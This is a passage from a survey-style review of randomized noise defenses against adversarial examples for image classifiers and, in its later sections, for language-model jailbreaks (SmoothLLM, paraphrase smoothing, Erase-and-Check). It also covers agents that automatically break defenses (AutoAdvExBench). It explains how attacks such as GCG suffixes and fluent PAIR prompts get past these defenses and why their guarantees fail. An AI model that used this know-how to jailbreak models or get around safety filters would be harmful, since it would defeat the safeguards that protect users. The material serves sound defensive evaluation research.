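The choice of attack mattered as much as the gradient. With the same improved gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under plain PGD with averaging. AutoAttack's default version does not suit randomized defenses, so high accuracy under it is weak evidence that a noise defense works.

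*DiffAttack* (2023) used a different method from Lee and Kim's and reached almost the same figure, cutting the original 70.64% to 46.88%. The true value may be lower than both figures. *ADBM* (2024) argues that the evaluations up to then were still too weak, because Lee and Kim's shortcut misses part of the gradient and other attacks used too few steps and draws.

A newer attack, DiffBreak (2025), uses a different threat model. It alters the image in broad, smooth patterns and keeps the result perceptually similar to the original, without limiting the size of the change at each pixel. A diffusion model has trouble removing such changes because they look like part of a natural image. In tests by *TARO* (2026), a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under this attack. This result does not refute the 47% figure, which applies only to changes of up to 8/255,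 or any certificate, which covers only a stated distance. A new purifier that *TARO* proposes held up substantially better, but its designers ran the test themselves, as DiffPure's designers once did.

### The warning signs, and what passing them proves

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defense may be obfuscating gradients:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
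2. Attacks without access to the model succeed more often than attacks with full access.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these signs describes something that should be impossible if the attack works properly. For example, an iterative attack can do anything a one-step attack can, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation can replace the image with a picture of something else. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended network left it at 80%.

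Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of gradient obfuscation might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat them as a checklist and claimed that a defense was sound if it showed none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection (2019), which had passed all five checks. This defense adds Gaussian noise inside the network, learns how strong the noise should be, and also uses adversarial training.

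Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They attacked them with a single gradient step, with ten PGD steps, and with ten PGD steps averaged over 25 draws:

| Network | Clean | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Noise on the weights, one level per layer | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
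| Noise on the weights, one level per weight | 79.8% | 72.4% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise on the layer outputs, one level per layer | 82.1% | 67.3% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Without averaging, the noise seemed to add between 4 and 12 points of robust accuracy. With averaging, every noisy network had lower robust accuracy than the plain one, though the noise did raise clean accuracy.

The table also suggests why the checklist missed the problem. The checklist detects attacks that break down, but the noise only weakened this one. Against the noisy networks, ten steps still beat one, as they should, and larger budgets still helped, but the attack fell short of what a better one could do. A warning sign is therefore good evidence against a defense, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the defense works. Ford and colleagues' test of accuracy under Gaussian noise has the advantage of not depending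 on an attack.

Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the checklist, but noted that it may not catch everything. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with four noise defenses whose designers had already tested them with EOT. The loss surface of these networks is rough, so the exact gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient direction a short distance away. EOT doesn't fix this, because it averages over the defense's noise but computes every gradient at the same point.

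Their attack also averages over $m$ points scattered around the current image:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_j(x+\eta_i), y), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $f_j$ is the network with its $j$-th draw of internal noise. Averaging over Gaussian copies of the input is the operation that defines a smoothed classifier, here turned into a tool for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, with 100 PGD steps, it cut the accuracy of parametric noise injection from 31.4% to 13.7%, and that of the strongest of the four defenses, which uses correlated noise, from 58.6% to 37.6%. It also worked on k-winners-take-all, which fell from 48.2% to 30.7%.

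### Attacks by AI agents

Sometimes the flaw is in the test code. Nicholas Carlini's 2024 paper "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre", listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, describes such a flaw in the testing of a defense named Sabre.

Finding such flaws takes expert time, and AI agents have started to do some of the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defense. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from published research and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating defenses.

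In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent defeated 21% of the research defenses. In the July conference version, Carlini and colleagues reported that their strongest combination of agents defeated 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone defeated 30% of the research defenses, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 defeated 13%. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so agents would probably do better now.

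A successful attack on the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken, because the benchmark may use a simplified version or poor settings. Published attacks had also already broken some of the defenses, and the models might have seen those attacks in training. That exposure seems to have mattered little in March 2025, since giving an agent the paper that described the attack did not significantly improve its results. The 63% of research defenses that survived are not necessarily robust.

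*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents developed new attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defense should at least survive this kind of automated search. Designers of noise defenses often test them with a single adaptive attack that they write themselves and have little reason to make strong. Automated search would replace that attack with thousands of attempts by a program without that conflict of interest.

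### The case for randomised defenses

Noise defenses have some theoretical support. According to Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) and Pal and Vidal (2020) analysed attack and defense as a game and showed that a defender can do better by adding uniform noise than by predicting deterministically.

Randomness can help a defender. Suppose the defender has two classifiers that both label an image correctly. One perturbation within the budget fools only the first, another fools only the second, and none fools both. If the defender always uses the first classifier, the attacker sends the perturbation that fools it and wins every time. If the defender picks a classifier at random after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, the attacker wins only half the time. Knowing the defender's code doesn't improve those odds, because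 the attacker can't know which classifier will be drawn.

The argument assumes that no single perturbation fools both classifiers. EOT searches for a perturbation that fools all the versions at once, and it found one for most published defenses. Xie and colleagues' 12,528 versions of an image all go to the same network, and one perturbation made that network wrong on ten draws out of ten. Gao and colleagues advise designers to use randomness to choose between independent ways of solving the task, so that a perturbation against one does not carry over to the others. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* breaks another group of defenses and concludes that randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled reason to include it.

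In practice, the gains have been more modest. Pal and Vidal tested uniform noise only on handwritten digits against PGD, and the gain was small. Wu and colleagues tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks against nine attacks at a budget of 8/255, adding uniform noise of up to the same size to each adversarial example before classifying it. For TRADES, a network from 2019, the noise cut the success rate of the query-only Square attack from 40.55% to 32.21%. Against PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, the reductions were generally below four percentage points.

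Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far adversarial examples lie past the decision boundary. Query attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so their examples lie just past it. The effect is clearest in a network without adversarial training, where noise raised accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37% on examples from one smallest-perturbation attack but left it at 0% on PGD examples, which use the whole perturbation budget.

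An attacker can choose among attacks, so a fair score counts an image as safe only if all nine fail. By that measure, noise changed the accuracy of seven of the eight adversarially trained networks by less than 0.3 points, and that of the eighth by 1.7. Wu and colleagues then replaced the random noise with a perturbation that the defender computes for each image by raising the loss for all the classes. This increased the worst-case accuracy of the eight networks by 2.3 to 4.1 points. But the adversarial examples were made against the networks without this extra step, so an adaptive attack could reduce the gains.

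DiffPure kept more accuracy even under Lee and Kim's attack, where an ordinary classifier defended by it scored 46.84% at 8/255, compared with about 0% undefended. That is about the same as the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the original form of adversarial training, and DiffPure used no adversarial examples in training. The 46.84% is still an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and the best adversarially trained models now score far higher.

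## Does the randomness itself help, or only the averaging?

A noise defense usually changes a classifier in two ways. It makes the answers unpredictable, and it adds a step such as a vote or a denoising model, which moves the decision boundary. Fixing the random seed separates the two effects, because the defense then adds the same noise every time, which removes the unpredictability but keeps the added step. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, ran this comparison on three defenses and advised designers to avoid randomness whenever possible.

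### Sending the same input again

Against a random defense, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and wait for an unlucky draw. This takes no gradients, scores or optimisation. If the defense labels an input correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it labels it correctly on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$:

| Correct on each try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
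| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker. How much accuracy a randomized classifier loses to repetition depends on how its errors are spread across images. If it is always right on 99% of images and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 99% however often the attacker tries. If every image has a 1% chance of error on each try, accuracy falls to 37% after 100 tries.

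Voting over many noisy copies makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by resubmitting the same image. Suppose the base classifier labels 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly and gives the rest one other label. A single noisy copy is wrong 40% of the time. A vote over 100 copies fails to produce a correct majority only 2.7% of the time, but if the attacker submits the image 100 times, the chance that every vote is correct is still only 6%. With 1,000 copies per vote, failures are so rare that resubmitting is pointless.

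Lucas and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. Smoothing with fresh noise was less robust to repeated tries than smoothing with fixed noise at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used for prediction. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains on close votes, which turns most of an attacker's lucky draws into abstentions. But its failure probability of 0.001 applies to each prediction separately, so it doesn't bound the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in thousands of tries.

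### Using the same noise every time

An attacker who knows the model and the noise could still find fixed noise easier to beat than random noise. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running PGD against fixed and random versions of each defense on CIFAR-10. For smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote used about five copies. For a defense that adds noise and then cleans the image with an energy-based model (a network that also scores how natural an image looks), their robust accuracy was nearly identical even with one copy.

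DiffPure, the diffusion-based cleaning defense from the previous section, did lose robust accuracy, falling from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed pattern. Its accuracy was 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and with three it matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising.

The remaining 21 points are weak evidence that randomness itself helps. An attacker who knows the three patterns has almost nothing to guess, so the gain probably arose because the attack did not average over them. The 88% is also far above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured with better gradients.

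Smoothing loses its certificate when the seed is fixed, because the certificate relies on noise that the attacker could not have planned for. An attacker who knows the draws in advance can look for an input on which those draws are unrepresentative. PGD did not benefit from this knowledge in the experiments, and Lucas and colleagues left the mismatch between theory and measurement for future work.

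Deterministic defenses are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose checking a gradient attack by brute force in a slice of the input space with one to six dimensions. They compare PGD with a search over a regular grid of points in the same slice. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92% of the images known to have an adversarial example in the slice, and the grid found 98%. On k-winners-take-all, the jagged-loss defense from the previous section, PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%, a sign of gradient obfuscation.

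### Why noise hampers attackers who can only send queries

Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes query attacks harder. Noise can be larger than the differences between answers that these attacks rely on.

An attacker who sees scores typically compares the score at $x$ with the score at $x + \mu u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the step size. The defender adds fresh noise to each query. If the score is roughly linear near $x$ with gradient $g$, the attacker observes

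$$f(x+\mu u+\sigma v_1) - f(x+\sigma v_2) \approx \mu\, g\cdot u + \sigma\, g\cdot(v_1 - v_2)$$

where $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are lists of standard Gaussian numbers. The part that the attacker wants has a typical size of $\mu\|g\|$, and the interference has a typical size of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\|g\|$. The gradient's length cancels, so only the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\mu$ matters.

Sending each point $M$ times and averaging the scores divides the interference by $\sqrt{M}$. The attacker then judges correctly whether a step raises or lowers the score with probability

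$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

At $\sigma = 0.02$ this gives:

| Attacker's step size | 1 query per point | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51% | 54% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 77% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 94% | 98% |

Making the step ten times larger helps as much as sending a hundred times as many queries. But the score is not linear over long distances, so a large step gives the wrong slope.

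Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived the same ratio differently, from bounds on how fast such attacks converge. Their defense adds one draw of Gaussian noise to each query and takes no vote, because a vote would give the attacker less noisy answers. When both the noise and the attacker's step were 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, as expected, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

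They then let the attacker tune both the step size and the number of repeats, up to ten. These are the success rates on an ImageNet network, with 10,000 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255):

| | No defense | Noise 0.02 | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.9% | 73.0% | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| NES | 100% | 75.5% | 27.6% | 13.6% |
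| Bandit | 98% | 46.4% | 58.4% | 19.0% |
| SignHunter | 97% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 36.8% |
| Square | 100% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 61.4% |

Noise on its own barely slowed the Square attack, which changes blocks of pixels at a time and keeps each change that lowers the correct label's score. Adding noise to an adversarially trained network helped against all four attacks. One explanation is that this network tolerated more noise, so the defender could add more.

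Averaging alone restored some of the Square attack's success against random noise. With noise of 0.02 and a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging over ten repeats cut its failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%. The NES attack did slightly worse with averaging, because the repeats left fewer queries for further steps.

### Attackers who see only the label

Label-only attacks follow the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the predicted label. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, about 2.5 brightness steps, changed 25% of CIFAR-10 labels during label-only attacks but only 2.1% on clean images. The defense therefore has little effect on ordinary users, who rarely send images so close to the boundary.

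On ImageNet, this noise cut the average success rate of six query attacks, each allowed 20,000 queries per image and an L2 budget of 5.0, from 87.9% to 10.0%. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 75.47%. Qin and colleagues argue that such results overestimate how well small noise protects a model, because the attackers had not increased their step size in response.

Byun and colleagues tested repeated queries. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, succeeded on 89.2% of undefended CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 queries, and on 22.7% with the noise. Sending every query 20 times and taking the majority label raised this to 46.6%, but used 200,000 queries. With 200,000 queries and no repeats, the attack succeeded on only 31.0%.

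They also argue that averaging can't fully undo the noise, because a network's average score over noisy copies differs from its score on the clean input. Their example is the function $x^\top x$, whose average under noise exceeds its clean value by $d\sigma^2$, a large error when the input dimension $d$ is 150,528. But that error is the same at every $x$, so it cancels when an attacker compares two points. Neural networks' average scores do differ from their clean scores, but the example does not show that this hurts the attacker, who only needs to fool the noisy system.

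An attack designed for noisy answers does much better than one that simply repeats each query. HopSkipJump finds the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the line between the original image and a mislabelled one, so one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) replaces this step with a search that models the chance of each label along the line as an S-shaped curve. The attack chooses each query to learn as much as possible about the curve, then calculates how many queries the next gradient estimate needs to be as accurate as it would be without noise.

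On handwritten digits, randomly changing 5% of the classifier's answers made the HopSkipJump attack's perturbations almost four times as long, while the PopSkipJump attack's stayed the same length. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran PopSkipJump against Gaussian input noise, random cropping and resizing, and randomly switched-off neurons. These defenses offered "almost no extra robustness" compared with the same network without the randomness. However, PopSkipJump needed up to a million queries per image at high noise, and the tests covered only digits and CIFAR-10. Noise therefore protects against a label-only attacker mainly by raising the number of queries, which matters only if someone limits or charges for them.

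Noise also does little against an attacker who uses outside information. Byun and colleagues tested a hybrid attack that takes its search directions from substitute networks, and input noise alone did not stop it. Combining the noise with adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

### Recent tests, and noise in the scores

Results from 2026 show the same dependence on the attack. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, gave each attack 1,000 queries per image. These are some of the success rates on CIFAR-10:

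| Attack | Change it limits | No defense | Input noise 0.01 | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | L2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| Square | L2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Bandit | L-infinity | 98.0% | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Square | L-infinity | 99.4% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
| BruSLe | L0 | 79.8% | 82.9% | 38.6% |

The noise did nothing against BruSLe, a sparse attack that replaces a few pixels completely. The step-size ratio is a likely reason, since replacing a pixel changes it far more than noise of 0.01 does.

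Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, report better results for noise. On 1,000 ImageNet images that a network had classified correctly, the Square attack with 2,500 queries left 1.6% correct without a defense, 46.4% with noise of 0.01 and 53.3% with 0.02. Javeri and colleagues, who used a different ImageNet network and fewer queries, found that Square still succeeded on 83.5% of images with noise of 0.01. Some of the gap may come from how each group counts a success, because a network with a random defense can mislabel an input once and label it correctly the next time.

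Other defenses put the noise elsewhere. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add it to the network's hidden layers. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all of the network's raw scores by one random factor per query. This randomizes the reported confidence but never changes the predicted label, so it affects neither clean accuracy nor label-only attacks.

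Researchers disagree about whether such score defenses should be random. Dashtbani and colleagues argue for randomness because they broke AAA, a deterministic defense that bends the reported scores into a wave so that the attacker gets stuck in false low points. Their attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. Gradient confusion, developed by Javeri and colleagues, is also deterministic and computes altered scores whose gradient points away from the true one. On ImageNet, the strongest adaptive version of the Square attack succeeded on 40.5% of images for AAA, 36.2% for random scaling and 30.1% for gradient confusion. The differences are modest, and the figures come from Javeri and colleagues themselves.

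Fu and colleagues tested random and deterministic versions of their defense, which reports one of two altered scores for each input. The two versions did about equally well. They chose the deterministic one because an attacker can resubmit an input to the random one until both scores appear, and then knows which is which. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when the scores are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both faces.

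### A defense built to be worthless

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) includes a noise defense written to show that a good score against known attacks can mean little. The paper plans a contest in which defenders submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles and attackers try to fool them. A warm-up round used three fixed attacks: one that follows the decision boundary using only the predicted labels, one that estimates gradients from scores (SPSA), and one that rotates and shifts the image.

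Brown and colleagues' three-line defense adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the image, runs the classifier, and replaces the scores with a 1 for the winning label and a 0 for the other. This completely stopped the label-only attack and SPSA. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the label-only attack follows, and the rounding hides the small score changes that SPSA measures. Brown and colleagues call the defense "uninteresting" because it doesn't make the classifier any more robust. In the main contest, attackers would see the defense's code, and a defense would have to survive 90 days to win.

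Noise and rounding work against each other. With noise, the share of queries that return "bird" changes smoothly as the image changes, because it is the vote share of a smoothed classifier. An attacker who sends enough queries can estimate that share and follow its slope, so the noise restores the information that rounding removed.

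## Does the same pattern hold for language models?

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't change by small amounts the way pixel values can, so text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. Random-noise defenses for text instead randomly replace, delete, hide or reword characters or words. The natural distance between two prompts is the number of edits that separate them, which corresponds to the L0 norm.

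Attacks on language models can also change more of the input. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. An attacker who perturbs a photograph has to keep it looking the same, so a limit on the size of the change is a reasonable threat model. Someone writing a jailbreak only has to preserve the aim of the request and can reword all of it. The model also returns text instead of a label, so a defense that takes a vote needs a judge to decide whether each response is a refusal. The judge is usually a list of typical refusal phrases or a second language model.

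### Voting over garbled copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. Their defense has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the model respond to every copy.
3. Have the judge decide which responses comply with a harmful request.
4. Take a majority vote and return a randomly chosen response that agrees with the majority.

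Robey and colleagues designed the defense after measuring how edits affect GCG, an automated attack that appends a machine-optimized suffix to a request. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, and on 51% of requests to Llama 2. When they changed a random 10% of the characters in each suffix, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. The full defense kept the success rate below 1% on both models when it replaced scattered characters and used more than six copies. With only two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the success rate was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

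The optimized suffixes behave like the shallow adversarial examples in the second section, which a little noise carried back over the decision boundary.

The noise garbles harmless prompts too. When 5% of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies of a prompt, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four choices per question, it fell from 33.1% to 25.8%, about what guessing would give. More noise did not always lower the measured jailbreak rate, because models often replied that a heavily garbled prompt made no sense, and some judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

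### Fluent requests survive the noise

A few typos do not change what a fluent request means. Robey and colleagues compared GCG with PAIR, an automated attack that produces fluent prompts. They also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable and uses no randomness. These are average success rates over Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
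|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimized suffixes) | 23.75% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| PAIR (fluent prompts) | 53% | 35.75% | 21.25% |

SmoothLLM stopped 97% of the GCG attacks that succeeded without it, but only 60% of the PAIR attacks. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between models. PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5, but only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna. The filter worked as well as the vote against optimized suffixes, so blocking gibberish does not require random noise.

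The kind of noise also matters. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) disrupted 10% of each prompt and took a vote over ten copies. Character edits cut GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR's only from 98% to between 72% and 78%. With word edits, GCG's success rate was higher, at 17% to 26%, and PAIR's was lower, at 50% to 60%. As with images, noise works best when it disrupts what the attack depends on, and a defender does not know in advance which attack will come.

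The two kinds of attack are not entirely distinct. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had a model paraphrase prompts with GCG suffixes, which often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction. Given two such paraphrases and a response, people picked the prompt that had produced the response 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so some suffixes seem to carry a meaning for the model.

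### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model refuses a single garbled copy of a jailbreak prompt. With $N$ copies, and with ties counting as refusals, the vote refuses with probability

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{j \,\geq\, N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

where $j$ is the number of copies that the model refuses.

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common:

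| Chance that the model refuses one copy | Vote over 10 copies refuses | Vote over 100 copies refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% | almost 0% |

The guarantee therefore depends entirely on $\alpha$. Robey and colleagues calculate it by assuming that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that the noise changes at least $k$ of them.

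Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 are the suffix, and the noise changes 24 characters at random. About ten of those changes fall in the suffix, and at least six do 98% of the time. If six changes are always enough to break the suffix, the model refuses 98% of the copies and the vote almost never fails.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack fails when its text is edited, so it cannot cover an attack that tolerates edits. The certificate that Cohen and colleagues proved for images doesn't need this assumption. It is based on the classifier's votes on noisy copies of one input, and it holds for any classifier.

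Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption "rarely holds in practice" even for optimized suffixes. As they changed more characters, attack success rates fell gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve falls from about 30% with no characters changed to 4.4% with six changed, and levels off at 1.3%. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher rate.

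They replace the strict assumption with a weaker one, that the jailbreak fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ once $k$ characters change. In the example above, with $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the model refuses at least 93% of the copies, so a vote over ten copies still almost always blocks the jailbreak. The result is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from measurements of known attacks. A new attack may tolerate edits better, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

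Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) explain in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the formula guarantees nothing for a fluent request. The meaning is spread across the whole prompt, so breaking it takes more edits than the noise makes, and the formula gives an $\alpha$ of zero. They tested this on six open-weight models with 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts. Character noise raised the attack success rate, and a perplexity filter caught nothing in 3,000 trials. The defenses failed even though nobody had tuned the prompts against them. For a given kind of attack, the choice of model affected safety more than the choice of defense did.

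### Rewording instead of garbling

If typos leave the meaning intact, a defender can try noise that changes the wording. Ji and colleagues have a language model rewrite each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways, such as correcting the spelling, replacing words with synonyms, summarizing or translating. A small network, trained on jailbreak and harmless prompts, picks the type of rewrite for each prompt. It mostly chose summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and light corrections for harmless prompts.

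On Vicuna, rewording cut the success rate of fixed PAIR prompts from 100% to 20%, while the versions of SmoothLLM cut it to between 46% and 56%. Rewording also did much less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. Without a defense, Vicuna met 46.8% of the requirements in an instruction-following test, compared with 44.2% with rewording and at most 29.2% with SmoothLLM.

Rewording prompts provides no certified guarantee of robustness. Proving one would require calculating how the distribution of rewritten prompts shifts when the attacker changes the original, and nobody can do that for a language model's paraphrases.

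Disrupt-and-Rectify, proposed by Lin and colleagues, combines both kinds of noise. It randomly edits characters and words in each copy of the prompt, has a language model rewrite each damaged copy as normal text, and then takes a vote over the responses. If most are refusals, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it answers the original prompt, so harmless users get a response to what they wrote.

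The design borrows from denoised smoothing for images, but the proof does not carry over. Lin and colleagues prove that the vote refuses with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, the theorem requires the model to refuse 89% of the single copies. They call this bound tight, but by the exact formula above, about 70% is enough. With two copies the required share exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the faster two-copy version they also tested.

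The theorem concerns voting and doesn't establish which prompts meet its condition. The paper fills that gap by assuming that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the noise disrupts. Its own tests contain exceptions. Fixed PAIR prompts still beat the full defense 20% of the time on Vicuna, and in each success the model complied with more than half of the copies.

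### Certificates that count edits

Random ablation, which hides most of an image's pixels and takes a vote, transfers directly to text. As with images, the votes can provide a certificate, which for text covers changes to a limited number of tokens. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the system's instructions and formatting intact, hide all but a random few of the user's tokens, and train the model to recognise harmful requests from what remains. On Llama 3, the defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

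The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues print can certify a label that has too few votes. As with hidden pixels, the winning label needs more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$ of the votes, where $\Delta$ is the share of copies that contain an edited token. The algorithm requires only more than half of the votes and more than $\Delta$. If each copy keeps half of the tokens, a single edited token appears in half of the copies. The algorithm would then certify a label with 60% of the votes, although the attacker could reduce it to 10%. The certified distances can therefore be too large, but the 1.2% does not depend on the formula.

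*CluCERT* (2025) filters and denoises the text before the vote, and computes the certified radius for the filtered text. A guarantee for the user's original prompt would also need a proof that a few edits cannot greatly change what the filter keeps.

Erase-and-Check (2023), which Pratap and colleagues also audited, has a sound proof for a narrower case and uses no randomness. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has appended a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one of those versions is the original harmful request. The defense therefore detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without a suffix. The proof requires no assumption about how fragile the suffix is. But every version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt, and in tests by Ji and colleagues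 the defense cut Vicuna's instruction-following score from 46.8% to 22.9%.

Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only prompts within a few edits of one the system already refuses. An attacker who rewords the whole request changes most of its tokens, just as a dense perturbation changes every pixel and defeats random ablation.

### Models that also process images

Vision-language models take an image along with the text, so Gaussian noise can again be added to the image. The remaining obstacle is that the model rarely produces the same sentence for two noisy copies of an image, so a vote over whole responses would have no winner.

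*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by sorting the responses into classes before the vote. The classes can be harmful and harmless, the commands a robot accepts, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The certificate then guarantees that the class of the response stays the same for perturbations within a certain radius, though the wording may vary.

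The guarantee assumes a limit on how often the classifier that sorts responses into harmful and harmless makes mistakes. If it mislabels at most 5% of the responses, an observed vote share of 99% guarantees a true share of only 94%. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this reduces the radius from 0.58 to 0.39. The limit also has to hold for attacked images, or an attacker could look for harmful responses that the classifier mistakes for harmless ones.

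Seferis and colleagues also report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies are enough, with minimal loss. This matters because the model must write a whole response for each copy. The loss cannot be small for every image, though, because using fewer copies lowers the maximum radius that sampling can certify.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), current certificates apply most naturally to single components of a multimodal model that process images or other inputs. Certifying the whole chain, including how the model combines its inputs and follows instructions, remains difficult. A bound on changes to the image gives no protection against an attacker who rewrites the accompanying text.

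### How the defenses fared under attack

Lin and colleagues tested each defense twice with PAIR, first using fixed prompts made against the undefended model, then running the attack directly against the defended one. The table gives the success rates and, in the last column, Vicuna's accuracy on an instruction-following test.

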